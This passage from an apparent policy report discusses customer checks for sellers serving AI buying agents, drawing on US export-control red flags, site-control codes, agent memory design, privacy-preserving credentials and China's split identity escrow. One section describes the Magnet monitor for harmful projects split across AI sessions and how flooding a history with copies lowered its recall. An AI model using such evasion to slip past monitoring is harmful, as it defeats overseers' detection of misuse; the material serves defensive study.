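Wrong matches are a serious limitation. If 10,000 conversations were active during the search period, a 1.5% rate of wrong matches would produce about 150 innocent matches alongside the right one. A stricter setting with nine planted features lowered the rate to 0.2%, or about 20, but found only 79% of marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues treat the matches as candidates for review, and an investigator would need other evidence before acting against an account.

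The tests may also overstate how well the method works. Marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than unmarked ones, which could have made them easier to detect, and the wrong-match rate for hacking tasks is based on only 150 sessions. The method cannot trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own computers, and it needs the model company to keep logs and cooperate. Even then it identifies only an account, so if the operator bought access illicitly, it may lead only to the reseller.

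The security company could prepare for such a search at almost no cost by printing a unique reference code in the visible text of each report and recording when it delivered the report. If the report later turned up in an attack, investigators could ask model companies to search for the code. An intruder's software could remove the code, but a careless intruder might not bother.

### When the buying agent presents nothing

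Many buying agents will offer only a payment. The KYAPay rules also require a seller to treat an invalid token as if the agent had sent none. Every seller therefore needs a policy for anonymous orders, and it should depend on the service.

The security company can still sell the basic scan to an anonymous buyer that shows the site owner's consent, but it should decline the weakness search before it starts work or settles the payment.

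When a seller refuses an agent, it should tell the agent what evidence would be enough and which issuers it accepts. The agent could then obtain a credential and try again, or refer the matter to a person. A hotel without an LEI or a KYAPay token should be able to open an account by submitting ordinary company documents. The security company could then link the account to the agent's key, so that later orders need no new paperwork. A customer with a good reason for anonymity might instead offer a cryptographic proof that someone else has checked its identity.

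The seller should not accept the agent's own description of its principal as proof, however detailed. It also should not treat the lack of a credential as a sign of bad intent while so few agents have one. But it should never give an anonymous buyer easier access to a verified service than an identified one. Otherwise, a customer whose name appeared on a sanctions list could remove the credential and order again from a new wallet.

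## Asking what a service is for and acting on warning signs

A customer with valid credentials can still misuse what it buys, so a seller may also need to ask what an order is for. Exporters have a well-developed procedure for this. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives them six steps:

1. Look for red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest the wrong use, user or destination.
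2. If there are any, inquire.
3. Do not "self-blind" by cutting off information that would normally reach the company.
4. Make sure employees know how to handle red flags.
5. Reevaluate all the information after the inquiry.
6. If concerns remain, refrain from the sale, or give BIS the facts and wait.

Under this procedure, an exporter can rely on what a customer tells it without verifying it, unless there is a red flag or the law expressly requires it to check. But an exporter that takes steps to avoid learning bad information gets no protection from its ignorance, and BIS would usually treat those steps as making a violation worse.

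Most sellers of agent services are not legally exporters, but they could adopt the same balance for services in the conditional tier. That balance would be too lenient for the verified tier, where a dangerous order can look entirely normal. BIS has gone further for advanced chips. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including indirect owners, as part of complying with a new licence requirement.

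That requirement covers chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent company, in China or certain other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that the requirement narrows BIS's older position that remote access is not an export. A website scan uses far too little computing power to reach the threshold.

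### Red flags in an agent's order

BIS lists 29 red flags. Many concern freight or chip factories, but several have close equivalents in orders for security services:

| Official red flag | Equivalent for the security company |
|---|---|
| The buyer is reluctant to discuss the end use | The buying agent evades a question about why it wants the scan |
| The product does not fit the buyer's business, as when a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers | A bakery's agent orders a search for unknown weaknesses in a hospital's site |
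| The customer declines routine installation, training or maintenance | The customer wants the list of weaknesses but declines free advice on fixing them |
| A freight forwarder appears as the final destination | The order names a payment router, or an agent that only passes on orders, as the report's final user |
| The parts ordered could service a hundred machines in a country that has two | A firm that claims to run two hotel sites orders scans of a hundred |
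| A new customer wants something designed for a former customer that is now on a restricted list | A new wallet asks for the rest of a job that the seller refused to finish for someone else |

A seller should adapt the official list of red flags to its market, because a red flag has to be something abnormal there. One BIS red flag is a customer paying cash for a very expensive item when the terms call for financing, but every x402 buyer pays up front. Another, "little or no business background", describes any new wallet. A seller that treated these as red flags would have to question nearly every buyer.

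Evasiveness may also be a weaker warning sign when the buyer is an agent. A person who is lying may hesitate or refuse to answer, but a language model can produce a fluent reason for almost any order. Inconsistencies are more useful warning signs, such as a mismatch between the number of sites a firm says it runs and the number it wants scanned.

BIS's older web page, *Know your customer guidance*, also tells exporters to check government lists of restricted parties at this step. A seller can do that only if it has a name to check.

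#### Unknown and restricted owners

One red flag for hidden beneficiaries is uncertainty about who will ultimately own or use an item. BIS gives the example of chipmaking equipment going to a distributor with no factory. Suppliers ordinarily customise such equipment for the end user or install it themselves. The distributor would never use the equipment, so the real customer must be someone else, and the exporter has to resolve the uncertainty before going ahead.

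BIS applies this warning sign in particular to items for which the exporter would typically know the end user. Read more broadly, it would cover every agent that orders for an unnamed principal. A seller of fifty-cent scans typically doesn't know the end user, but a company that searches for unknown weaknesses would normally arrange the work with the site's owner. It should therefore stop the sale if an intermediary orders the work and will not name the owner.

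A later red flag applies when an exporter knows that a foreign party to a sale has an owner on certain US restricted lists. The exporter must then find out how much of the company that owner holds, and if it can't, it may need a licence. The flag comes from BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended restrictions on listed parties to foreign companies they own at least 50% of, directly or indirectly. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS borrowed the concept from sanctions law, then suspended the rule within two months because of trade negotiations with China.

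The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. On that day, BIS published *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which extends it until 10 January 2027. The ownership flag is therefore not in force in early December 2026, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again.

Another flag comes close to describing an agent service. Under it, providers of computing power that help foreign customers train AI models should ask whether the customer intends to export the finished model. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this flag applies to a category of controlled model weights that BIS has just abolished.

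### Asking for proof of control

An exporter inquires only after a red flag or when a rule requires it, but the security company has to question every buyer of a basic scan. It can ask a question that an intruder will usually struggle to answer.

Suppose a buying agent orders scans of a hotel's main website and its separate booking site. The selling agent asks who owns the sites and what the report is for. The buying agent replies that it works for the firm that maintains them, and that the hotel owns both and wants to fix any problems. This answer is plausible, but an intruder's agent could give the same one.

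The selling agent therefore generates a random code for each site and gives the buying agent an hour to publish it there, at an address that only an administrator can change. Ten minutes later, the selling agent finds the right code on the main site but none on the booking site. The buying agent explains that it has no access to the booking site because another company hosts it.

The selling agent scans the main site and charges fifty cents. It declines to scan the booking site until a code appears there, so it does not have to decide whether the explanation is true. It suggests that the buying agent ask the hosting company to publish a code.

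Companies that issue security certificates for websites use much the same test. For a scan, it has several advantages over an identity check. An intruder with a genuine passport would pass an identity check but normally could not publish the code, and hiring a front customer would help only if the front controlled the site. An honest hotelier can pass without giving a name. Software can do the check for almost nothing, so a seller can afford it even on a fifty-cent sale.

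The code proves control of the site, but not the owner's consent. A former contractor with a working password could publish it. So could an intruder who had already broken in, although the report might then be less valuable to them. The seller also has to choose carefully the address where the code must appear, because many sites let visitors upload files, and a code in a folder of customer photographs would prove very little.

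The code also can't show where the report will go. The security company could reduce the risk of a leak by sending the report only to an email address at the hotel's domain, but the hotel would then have to pass it on to the firm.

### Asking for a statement of use

For many services, the customer cannot prove that it controls a target. Someone who buys a people search does not control the person they are looking for, and a purchase of computing time may have no target at all. The seller then has to ask how the customer plans to use the service.

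BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) suggests what exporters of AI chips should put in a customer's statement. Much of it would suit an agent's order form:

- the customer's name, contact details and line of business
- its role, such as purchaser, intermediary or end user
- whether it will use the item itself, keep it in stock, resell it or provide a service with it
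- the end user's name and address, if the customer is not the end user and knows who is
- where the customer and the end user, or their ultimate parent companies, have their headquarters
- a promise to follow the export rules and pass the same obligations on to later buyers
- the name, title and signature of the person who certifies all this

A selling agent could request these details in a short form, which the buying agent could sign with the same key it uses for the order. The question about resale is especially useful in agent markets, because an agent that buys for others may truthfully identify its own operator but never mention the user it is buying for.

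BIS also advises exporters to tell customers about the restrictions before doing business with them. If the selling agent published its questions with its price, honest buyers could prepare their answers, and buyers with something to hide might go elsewhere.

Customers can lie when asked what a service is for. Miller & Chevalier describe recent enforcement cases involving front companies and falsified end-user statements. BIS tells exporters to look for errors and omissions, such as a telephone number from the wrong country, and to treat a refusal to attest as a possible red flag. It also recommends that chip suppliers visit data centres or use independent auditors to confirm what customers have told them. Most sellers of online services couldn't afford a visit, but they could check a customer's stated business against public records.

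Even an unverified statement has some value, because the seller can compare it with later orders, and a false one may help an investigator show that the customer intended to deceive. But a seller should not accept an elaborate statement in place of proof of control when that proof is available, because a language model can write a convincing page about a hotel's security needs in a few seconds.

### Whether wiping an agent's memory is self-blinding

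BIS's example of self-blinding is a company that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss how they will use a product. The software equivalent would be instructing the selling agent never to ask about purpose, or filtering out any mention of it before the order reaches the agent.

A language model normally starts each session with no memory of earlier ones unless the surrounding software supplies it. Suppose the security company's agent refuses a customer who admits that the site belongs to a competitor. If the company keeps no record of the exchange, the customer can return a minute later with a more acceptable explanation.

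There is a good argument that this design is self-blinding, because the company received the admission in the normal course of business and has arranged to lose it. An employee who heard the same admission would still remember it that afternoon. A seller could also exploit the design by letting its agent refuse obvious cases, which looks responsible, while ensuring that no refusal affects another sale.

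On the other hand, a seller that leaves a model's default behaviour alone has not clearly cut off a flow of information. It has declined to build a record that BIS's guidance does not expressly call for. Sellers also have legitimate reasons to wipe an agent's memory. Doing so can keep a report on one hotel's weaknesses from leaking into a conversation with another customer, and can stop malicious instructions hidden in one order from influencing later ones. Keeping less information also protects customers' privacy.

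Whether a seller can defend not keeping information about warning signs should probably depend on its motive and on how it treats other information. A company would have trouble defending itself if it kept enough information about customers to offer them discounts but not its reasons for refusing them, or if it began deleting records after noticing red flags in them.

A seller can avoid most of the dilemma by keeping its own records separate from the agent's memory. The security company could clear the agent's working memory after every sale but keep a short entry recording the wallet or credential, the site, any red flag and the outcome. The entry would not need to contain the report or the conversation. The agent would check these entries before accepting the next order.

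### What a seller knows when nobody reads the logs

Whether an exporter has broken the rules often depends on what it knew, and BIS counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. According to Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, American anti-bribery law has applied the same standard since 1988 to bribes that companies pay through third parties. Companies that act through intermediaries are therefore familiar with it.

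Export Law Blog points out that neither the definition of knowledge nor the rule against knowing violations addresses when a company knows something, or whether every employee's knowledge counts as the company's. In its guidance, BIS warns only that an employee's knowledge "can be imputed" to the firm.

It is harder to establish what a company knew when software handles the sale. Suppose a buying agent mentions in a message to a security company's selling agent that its client wants to get into a rival's booking system. The selling agent runs the scan anyway and logs the message, but no person ever reads it. It is unclear whether the security company knew what the client wanted.

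The case for attributing the agent's knowledge to the company is that the company chose to have software deal with its customers. If a sales clerk had read the message, BIS could attribute the clerk's knowledge to the firm, and a firm should not escape responsibility by replacing the clerk with software. The company could also have had a second model search its logs for such remarks at little cost.

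The case for saying no is that BIS's definition refers to facts known to a person, and a language model is not legally a person. A busy seller may store millions of messages. If the law treated all of them as known, the seller would be responsible for things nobody could realistically have noticed, and would have a reason to store as little as possible.

An unread message among millions seems a weak basis for saying that the company knew. But if the selling agent marks an order as suspicious and the company has arranged for nobody to see the alert, that arrangement looks like wilful avoidance. It would be worse if the agent then completed the order anyway.

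BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed a test that would have suited software better. An exporter would have counted as knowing a fact if a reasonable person in its situation would have concluded that the fact was more likely than not. A court could apply that test to the security company without asking what went on inside the agent. But the current definition still has the older wording.

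#### People who can act on an alert

Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software and hardware, was penalized after it kept selling despite warning signs about a customer. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS alleged in July 2025 that Cadence had reason to know the customer was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on a restricted list. Cadence's legal team identified the red flags and worked to drop the customer, but the company then exported to an associated entity. Cadence pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case, and its combined penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million.

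A seller with several agents could easily make a similar mistake. One agent might refuse a customer while another, which sells code, accepts an order from the same key. The agents need a shared list of unresolved red flags, and someone at the company has to be responsible for it.

BIS wants exporters to have procedures that bring red flags to responsible senior officials. A small seller could specify which flags the agent may resolve alone, such as a missing code, and which it must send to a named person. That person needs enough time and training to handle the flags they receive. If the security company's agent sends its owner 500 alerts a day, the owner will probably stop reading them. In June 2026, BIS imposed a penalty of about $36 million on the German engineering company Bosch for sales involving Huawei, and found that a small compliance team without enough expertise or resources had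 contributed directly to the violations.

### Deciding after the answer

Once the customer has replied, the seller has to judge whether the reply explains the red flag. Software can easily get this wrong by recording only that the customer filled in the form. An agent that asks a bakery why it wants a hospital scanned should not proceed just because the bakery wrote "security purposes".

The agent should compare the answer with the order, the customer's earlier statements and any facts it can check independently. It should also keep a record of the first answer if the customer changes it. A buyer that claims to own a site, fails to publish the code and then says it is an academic researcher has raised a new red flag.

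How much the seller should investigate depends on what it sells. BIS's 2004 proposal would have required an inquiry "reasonable for a party in your circumstances". Under that standard, a manufacturer of specially ordered equipment might have had to investigate more thoroughly than a distributor of off-the-shelf goods. The same distinction would justify asking a few automatic questions before a basic scan and talking with the hotel before a search for weaknesses.

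An exporter that goes ahead with a transaction despite an unexplained red flag risks being found to have known of a violation. It can instead refrain from the transaction or give BIS the facts, usually in a licence application. BIS (2022) gave chip manufacturers the same two choices if they know that a customer on a restricted list is using a third party to hide its involvement.

No government office reviews proposed website scans, so the security company can't hand over the decision in this way. Its agent can hold the order for an employee, who can contact the site's owner or refuse the order. Official review would also be too slow for most agent trade. Under the 2004 proposal's safe harbour, exporters could report the red flags they had resolved and gain protection from enforcement over them. BIS expected to answer most reports within 45 days. A factory might wait that long for a machine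 tool, but a hotel that fears it has been hacked needs a scan the same day.

Banks also face the problem of explaining a refusal without revealing every warning sign, because they must keep their reports of suspicious activity secret. According to Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026), five US agencies clarified in September 2026 that a bank may still ask about a transaction's purpose or the source of the money. It may also tell a customer that an account restriction could relate to suspected fraud, as long as it does not reveal that a report exists.

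### Linking orders over time

A customer can also split a harmful project into orders that each look harmless, so the seller has to look at several orders together. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes a detector that does this for users of AI systems. The detector keeps a checklist of what each user has obtained and ignores the reasons the user gave. The paper argues that a user can easily invent an innocent purpose but will find it harder to disguise the product.

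The detector works as follows:

1. Experts choose the types of harm to look for and list the components that each one requires.
2. After every session, a language model reads the AI system's outputs and marks which components it supplied. The result is a row of ones and zeros.
3. The detector combines all of one user's rows with a logical OR, so a component that appears in any session stays marked. Repeated and harmless sessions add nothing.
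4. The detector flags the user when the combined row covers a chosen fraction of the components for any harm.

Suppose the security company listed four components of an attack on a website. A customer's first order supplies the first component (1000), the second order supplies none (0000) and the third order supplies the third component (0010). The combined row is 1010, which is two of the four components. With a threshold of one half, the third order would trigger a flag.

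Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. The harmless material included real ChatGPT conversations. All three detectors used the same language model and library of harms. In the results below, precision is the share of flags that were correct, recall is the share of attacks the detector caught, and F1 combines the two. Magnet's precision can be calculated from its recall and F1.

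| Detector | What it examines | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session | Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compression | The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | The accumulated checklist | About 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement came from looking beyond a single session, which both of the better detectors did. Magnet's recall was three percentage points higher than the compression detector's, which is only about five more attacks caught if half the scenarios were attacks.

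Isak and Dressman also tested whether a user could hide an attack by flooding the history with copies of one session. When the history had 25 times as many messages, the compression detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, and Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. Results in between were erratic. At 15 times as many messages, recall was 71% for the compression detector and 62% for Magnet. Copies should not change Magnet's checklist, so the language model that fills it in was probably inconsistent. Adding harmless sessions made little difference to any of the detectors.

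The study covered only two kinds of harm, phishing and incendiary weapons, and a checklist cannot catch an attack that no expert has described. The study also assumed that each user kept to one account. Isak and Dressman suggest linking activity through things that are harder to multiply than accounts, such as payment instruments, devices or internet addresses. Payment instruments would be a poor choice for x402 payments, because anyone can create another wallet for free. A KYAPay token would be better, since its code for the principal should let a seller recognise the same customer across different wallets.

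The security company can also link orders by target. If five wallets each order a scan of a different part of a hospital's site, the company can see the whole pattern in its records for that site, even if it doesn't know who owns the wallets. This would not reveal orders the customer placed with other sellers.

A permanent checklist could also cause trouble for good customers. A firm that maintains a hundred hotel sites might collect every component on the list within a year through ordinary work. The security company could keep a separate checklist for each site, or let old entries expire, though a patient intruder could wait for them to expire. When a checklist is full, the company should ask questions before refusing anyone. The maintenance firm could answer by publishing a fresh code on each site.

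## Checking customers without collecting everything about them

After a few months of careful checks, the security company could hold its customers' ownership records, their stated reasons for each order, a list of red flags and a history of every site it had scanned. Each record may have helped with a check, but it could also hurt an honest customer if someone else obtained it.

### How customer records cause harm

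The most familiar danger is a breach. A KYC provider usually sees everything on an identity document, even if the decision depends on only part of it, and a breach could expose it all (Piper, Wolf and Heiss, 2025, *Privacy-Preserving On-chain Permissioning for KYC-Compliant Decentralized Applications*). Intruders who stole the security company's files would also learn which hotels had unfixed weaknesses.

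An order can reveal commercial secrets even if the customer provides no identity document. An x402 payment request includes a web address, a description and a reason, all of which the seller and the facilitator can read (Stantchev, 2026, *Hardening x402*). If a hotel's agent gave "suspected breach" as its reason, both companies would learn of a possible breach that the hotel might not have disclosed to its guests.

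Stantchev built a filter that removes personal details before the agent sends a request. In a test on 2,000 synthetic requests, about 97% of the details it flagged were personal, but judging by its scores, it missed roughly one in six of the personal details. It looks for details such as names, email addresses and card numbers, so it would not remove a hint about a breach.

A public blockchain also records the payment. A competitor that identified the hotel's wallet could see when the hotel paid the security company, even if the security company kept no customer records.

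If many sellers use the same identity checker, that checker can build up a picture of what each customer buys. Age checks on websites show how this can happen. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reports that in US states that require age checks, one provider serves over 60% of the sites that verify visitors. That provider often collects face photographs, government IDs and the name of the site the person wants to visit.

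Identity checks also exclude people who lack the right documents. The privacy techniques below do not solve this, because most rely on an issuer that has already checked the customer's identity. A test that doesn't require proof of identity, such as asking the customer to publish a code on a website, excludes fewer people.

#### When the company that holds the records fails

A seller that promises to protect its customers' records may later go bankrupt and put those records up for sale. The AI companion service Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." But Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the proposed sale covered more than 21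 million US accounts. The records included private chats, internet addresses and the risk scores the company had given users it flagged.

Forty-two attorneys general objected that nothing in the deal limited what the buyer could do with the data, and that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, also reported that the company's privacy promises would end when the sale closed.

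In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the records would move with the platform so that adults could keep their accounts and chats, and that accounts of users under 18 would not transfer. It also said the buyer was committed to high privacy standards. The sale still needed court approval, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

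A failed security company could have similar records to sell. The risk scores should especially concern a seller that records red flags, because a new owner might treat an old, unresolved suspicion as fact.

### Revealing part of a credential

The simplest way to collect less is *selective disclosure*, in which a customer shows only some of the facts in a credential. A common version works like this:

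1. An issuer checks the hotel's documents and records facts such as its name, country, registration number and director.
2. The issuer adds a random number to each fact and turns the result into a hash, a short digital fingerprint that nobody can practically reverse. It then signs the list of fingerprints.
3. The hotel's agent sends the seller the signed list, together with only the facts the seller asked for and their random numbers.
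4. The seller's software recalculates the fingerprints of those facts and checks that they match the signed list.

The security company could learn that its customer is a registered French business without learning the director's name. The issuer knows all the facts but doesn't have to take part in the sale. A seller can still ask for every fact and refuse customers who decline.

If the hotel shows the same signed list to two sellers, they can compare records and see that they have the same customer. An issuer can prevent this by supplying many single-use copies, each with a different fingerprint. Porcelli notes that the issuer can still recognise a copy that a seller passes back to it.

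The EU requires its member states to offer residents digital identity wallets by December 2026. From 24 December, businesses that request credentials from these wallets must register. A small seller may therefore find it easier to accept evidence from a registered issuer than to request credentials directly from the wallets.

### Proving that someone is not on a list

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a customer show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The customer's software runs an agreed test on private data and produces a mathematical proof that it could not feasibly have produced if the test had failed.

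A proof that a hotel's owner is not on a sanctions list could work as follows:

1. An issuer verifies the owner's identity and signs a credential containing a number unique to that person.
2. A trusted body turns the sanctions list into a table with a slot for every possible number. It marks the slots of sanctioned people, leaves the rest empty and publishes a short fingerprint of the whole table. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) describes a suitable structure, the sparse Merkle tree, which can show that one slot is empty.
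3. The owner's software proves that the owner has a valid credential from the issuer and that the slot for the number in it is empty.
4. The seller checks the proof against the issuer's public key and the latest fingerprint of the table. It learns that the owner passed, but not the owner's name or number.

Real sanctions lists are messier because they contain aliases and different spellings of names. *zkSBOM* (2026), which uses similar proofs for lists of software components, notes that both sides must encode an entry the same way. Otherwise, a sanctioned person could truthfully prove that one spelling of their name is not on the list when another is. Blockchain addresses have an exact form, so the "proof of innocence" in *A Private Smart Wallet with Probabilistic Compliance* (2025) can check deposits against listed addresses, but a sanctioned person can open a new wallet that isn't listed.

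It would be more practical for the issuer to screen the customer's name, including the difficult comparisons, and sign the result. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach, in which a customer proves that an approved institution has certified them as "not sanctioned" and that the credential has not expired. The seller then relies on the issuer to screen carefully. The result can also go out of date when the authorities add a name to the sanctions list, and the seller cannot rescreen its customers without knowing who they are. Credentials that expire within a day or so would reduce the risk of outdated results.

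Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a system that lets one agent prove to another that an order is below a limit without revealing the order's size. Making a proof took 6.2 milliseconds and checking it took 1 millisecond. Proofs about identity credentials are more complicated, but Porcelli cites a method that takes less than a second on a phone.

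It is harder to check that the hidden information is true. Gopalakrishna explains that a proof shows that a hidden value passes a test, but not that the value matches the official record. Gopalakrishna proposes using secure hardware to certify which program read the original record, but tested this with only a mock version of the authority that would vouch for the hardware.

### Recognising a customer without a name

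A seller may need to recognize a returning customer even if it doesn't need to know who the customer is. The customer can use a *pseudonym*, a code that its wallet produces by combining a secret in its credential with the seller's name. A seller always receives the same code from the same customer, but another seller receives a different one. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the code comes from a valid credential without revealing which one. *BioBind* (2026) calls such a code a "scope-specific nullifier".

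KYAPay tokens also contain a customer code that differs by seller, but the issuer may be able to link a customer's codes because it creates the tokens. If the customer's wallet generates the codes instead, the issuer need not learn where the customer shops.

A pseudonym lets the security company block someone who has misused its service only if that person cannot easily get another. According to Porcelli, the current EU design lets people hold several pseudonyms for the same business and delete them. A customer the company refused could return a minute later under another pseudonym without being recognized. The EU's technical framework keeps a limit on pseudonyms as a long-term requirement, but the current design does not support one.

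Porcelli proposes tokens that give even more privacy. A person proves to an issuer that they have a state identity credential, and the issuer signs a limited number of tokens without seeing their contents. The person uses one token for each visit to a website. The website's operator learns only that an issuer they trust has vouched for someone.

Neither the issuer nor the website can match a token to a person from the token alone, although a visit right after the person collected new tokens would be a clue. People could still sell their tokens. A token also doesn't show whether a hotel has consented to a scan, so the security company would need the website code as well.

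### China's split between two agencies

None of these techniques gives investigators a name when an anonymous customer does serious damage. In an *identity escrow*, an outside body holds the customer's name and releases it only under agreed conditions. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that splits this job between two government agencies, a design the paper calls "split-knowledge binding".

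China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, knows who the person is but not which agents they use. The State Information Center (SIC), part of the country's economic planning agency, can tell which agents share an owner without knowing the owner's name. The China Internet Network Information Center gives each agent a readable address and holds no information linking agents to people.

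A person links an agent in five steps:

1. The person opens SIC's application, which sends them to the ministry's identity service.
2. The ministry verifies them, including by a facial check. It gives SIC a reference number and confirms that the person is real, but does not reveal the name. SIC always gets the same number for that person, while other organisations get different ones.
3. SIC creates a digital identifier for the person and stores it with the reference number.
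4. The person installs SIC's software where the agent runs and registers the agent's public key. SIC issues a credential that links the key to the digital identifier.
5. When a seller requires proof, the agent uses the credential to show that it belongs to a verified person or organisation. The seller keeps a record of that proof.

The person has to pass the identity check only once, but must register each new agent unless it shares an existing agent's software and key. For companies, the body that manages China's business registration data fills the ministry's role.

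To trace an agent, a legal authority first compels SIC to hand over the reference number, then compels the ministry to reveal the name that goes with it. Only the legal authority receives both pieces of information.

This arrangement protects customers from sellers. If the security company were breached or went bankrupt, its records from these checks would contain agents' addresses and orders but no names. Someone who stole only one agency's database could not connect a named person to an agent either. But the orders can still reveal who a customer is. For example, an agent that scans the same hotel every night probably works for that hotel.

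#### Front customers

He and colleagues admit that the system can trace an agent correctly and still reach the wrong person. An offender could pay or coerce someone to link the agent, or use a stolen identity to pass the check. They call the person whose name is on the record a "straw principal" and expect a black market because earlier real-name systems produced markets in verified accounts.

Checking each person only once makes it easier to use a front customer, because one recruit can then register any number of agents. A new facial check for every agent would make this harder, but it would also burden honest operators. Investigators who reached a front customer would need ordinary evidence, such as messages or payments, to find whoever they were acting for.

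#### Misuse by the state

A government that controls both agencies can compel both to cooperate. He et al. acknowledge that the system has no technical barrier against an improper trace, so only law and policy prevent one. The agencies do not tell people when an authority identifies them. Each agency may log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs to audit a complete trace.

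SIC can also disable all of one person's agents without knowing the person's name. It is supposed to do so only when an authorised government agency makes a formal request, but the rules on appeals remain unsettled, according to He and colleagues. A government could gradually extend tracing from serious crimes to minor offences or political activity. It could identify a journalist who was investigating its officials, even though the security company could not.

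He and colleagues consider escrow appropriate only if courts credibly constrain the authorities and private companies threaten users more than the state does. They do not judge whether China meets those conditions. Several of them work for organisations that built or operate the system, and He's company has a financial stake in it. They wrote before the public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and give no data on traces or misuse. Registration is voluntary under current law, but agents may have little choice if enough sellers require it.

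An issuer could make misuse harder by encrypting each name so that three of five independent bodies had to cooperate to read it. He and colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better than their design, but argue that a state would probably appoint the bodies. If the bodies were in different countries, one government would find it harder to control them, but they might respond too slowly when a hospital was under attack.

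### Who learns what

| Method | What the seller learns | What the issuer learns | Who can link purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective disclosure | The facts the customer reveals | All the facts in the credential, but not the purchases | Sellers that compare a reused credential, or an issuer that gets a copy back from a seller |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether the customer passes a test | The facts it certified, but not the purchases | Nobody from the proof alone |
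| Pseudonym for each seller | Whether the same customer has returned | Nothing about purchases if the customer's wallet creates the code | That seller |
| Single-use token | That a trusted issuer vouched for somebody | Who collected tokens, or a pseudonym for them, and how many | Nobody from the token alone |
| China's split escrow | The agent's address and that it has a verified owner | The ministry knows the person, and SIC knows which agents belong together | Sellers can link one agent's orders, SIC could link a person's agents with sellers' records, and a legal authority can add the name |

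Payments can undo much of this protection. If a hotel uses a different pseudonym with every seller but always pays from the same wallet, the wallet address still links its purchases. Separate wallets would help, although funding them from the same source could reveal that they belong to the same customer.

### The conflict with detecting split orders

An honest hotel benefits when nobody can connect its purchases, but so does an intruder, who might buy a list of hospital staff from one seller, a website scan from another and some code from a third. Detecting split orders like these requires linking a customer's purchases, which a private system is designed to prevent.

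One compromise is to let each seller link a customer's purchases from that seller, using a pseudonym the customer cannot reset. The security company could then detect a customer who spread a project over several orders, and block that customer without learning a name. No other seller would learn about the hotel's purchases, but the security company would miss a project split among sellers.

Sellers could extend the link across one risk tier. Every seller of a verified service, such as a search for unknown weaknesses, would ask the wallet for a code based on the tier's name instead of the seller's. They would all receive the same code for a given customer and could compare their records. Purchases of translations and weather forecasts would remain unlinkable. Shared codes would catch more split orders among the most dangerous services, but they would also let competing sellers see one another's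 customers. They would miss parts that an intruder bought in a lower tier, and sellers would have to agree on the tiers.

A trusted third party could compare activity across both sellers and tiers. Each seller would send it coded reports, and it would warn them only when a combination looked dangerous. The pending US bill on DNA orders proposes a shared system of this kind. Such a system could detect more than the other approaches, but it would become an attractive target for thieves and governments. Dividing its records between two organisations would reduce that risk but make its decisions harder to audit.

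Linking within one seller is a sensible default for conditional services because it gives up little privacy. Linking across a tier is easier to justify for verified services, whose customers have already identified themselves to an issuer or the seller. A central system makes most sense if experts can list the dangerous combinations in advance, as they partly can for DNA. Without such a list, the system would collect a great deal of information and its operators wouldn't know what to look for.

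Sellers can avoid part of the conflict by linking orders by target, which does not require recognising the customer. The security company can link scans of one hospital's site, and a people-search company could watch for repeated searches for one person. Neither method would catch an intruder who bought general-purpose tools without naming a target.

### What to keep, and for how long

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows businesses to collect personal data only for specific purposes, and requires them to collect only what they need for those purposes and delete it when they no longer need it. These rules still apply when a business replaces a name with a code, if it can connect the code to a person. Stantchev argues that a facilitator that receives personal details in x402 requests is processing them on someone else's behalf, which requires a contract that most deployments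 lack.

The limit on purpose matters for customer checks. If the security company collects a pseudonym to detect split orders, it should not also use it to charge frequent customers more. The GDPR sets no general number of days for keeping records, so a seller has to justify its own period. The following would be reasonable starting points, unless another law requires something different:

| Tier | What to store | What not to store | When to delete it |
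|---|---|---|---|
| Open | The payment record and, briefly, the order | Identity or purpose | The order after 30 days, and the payment record when tax law allows |
| Conditional | Pseudonym or wallet, target, result of the check, red flags, outcome and the report's reference code | Identity documents, the conversation or the finished report | After one year, unless an investigation is open |
| Verified | The same details, plus the credential's issuer and serial number, the authorisation, the statement of use, any names that need rescreening and who approved the order | Copies of identity documents once someone has verified them | Two years after the customer's last order |

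Keeping records for a year gives the seller time to notice a project spread over several months. Two years is the minimum in the proposed US rule for cloud providers. The seller should record how it resolved each red flag and let the customer correct mistakes.

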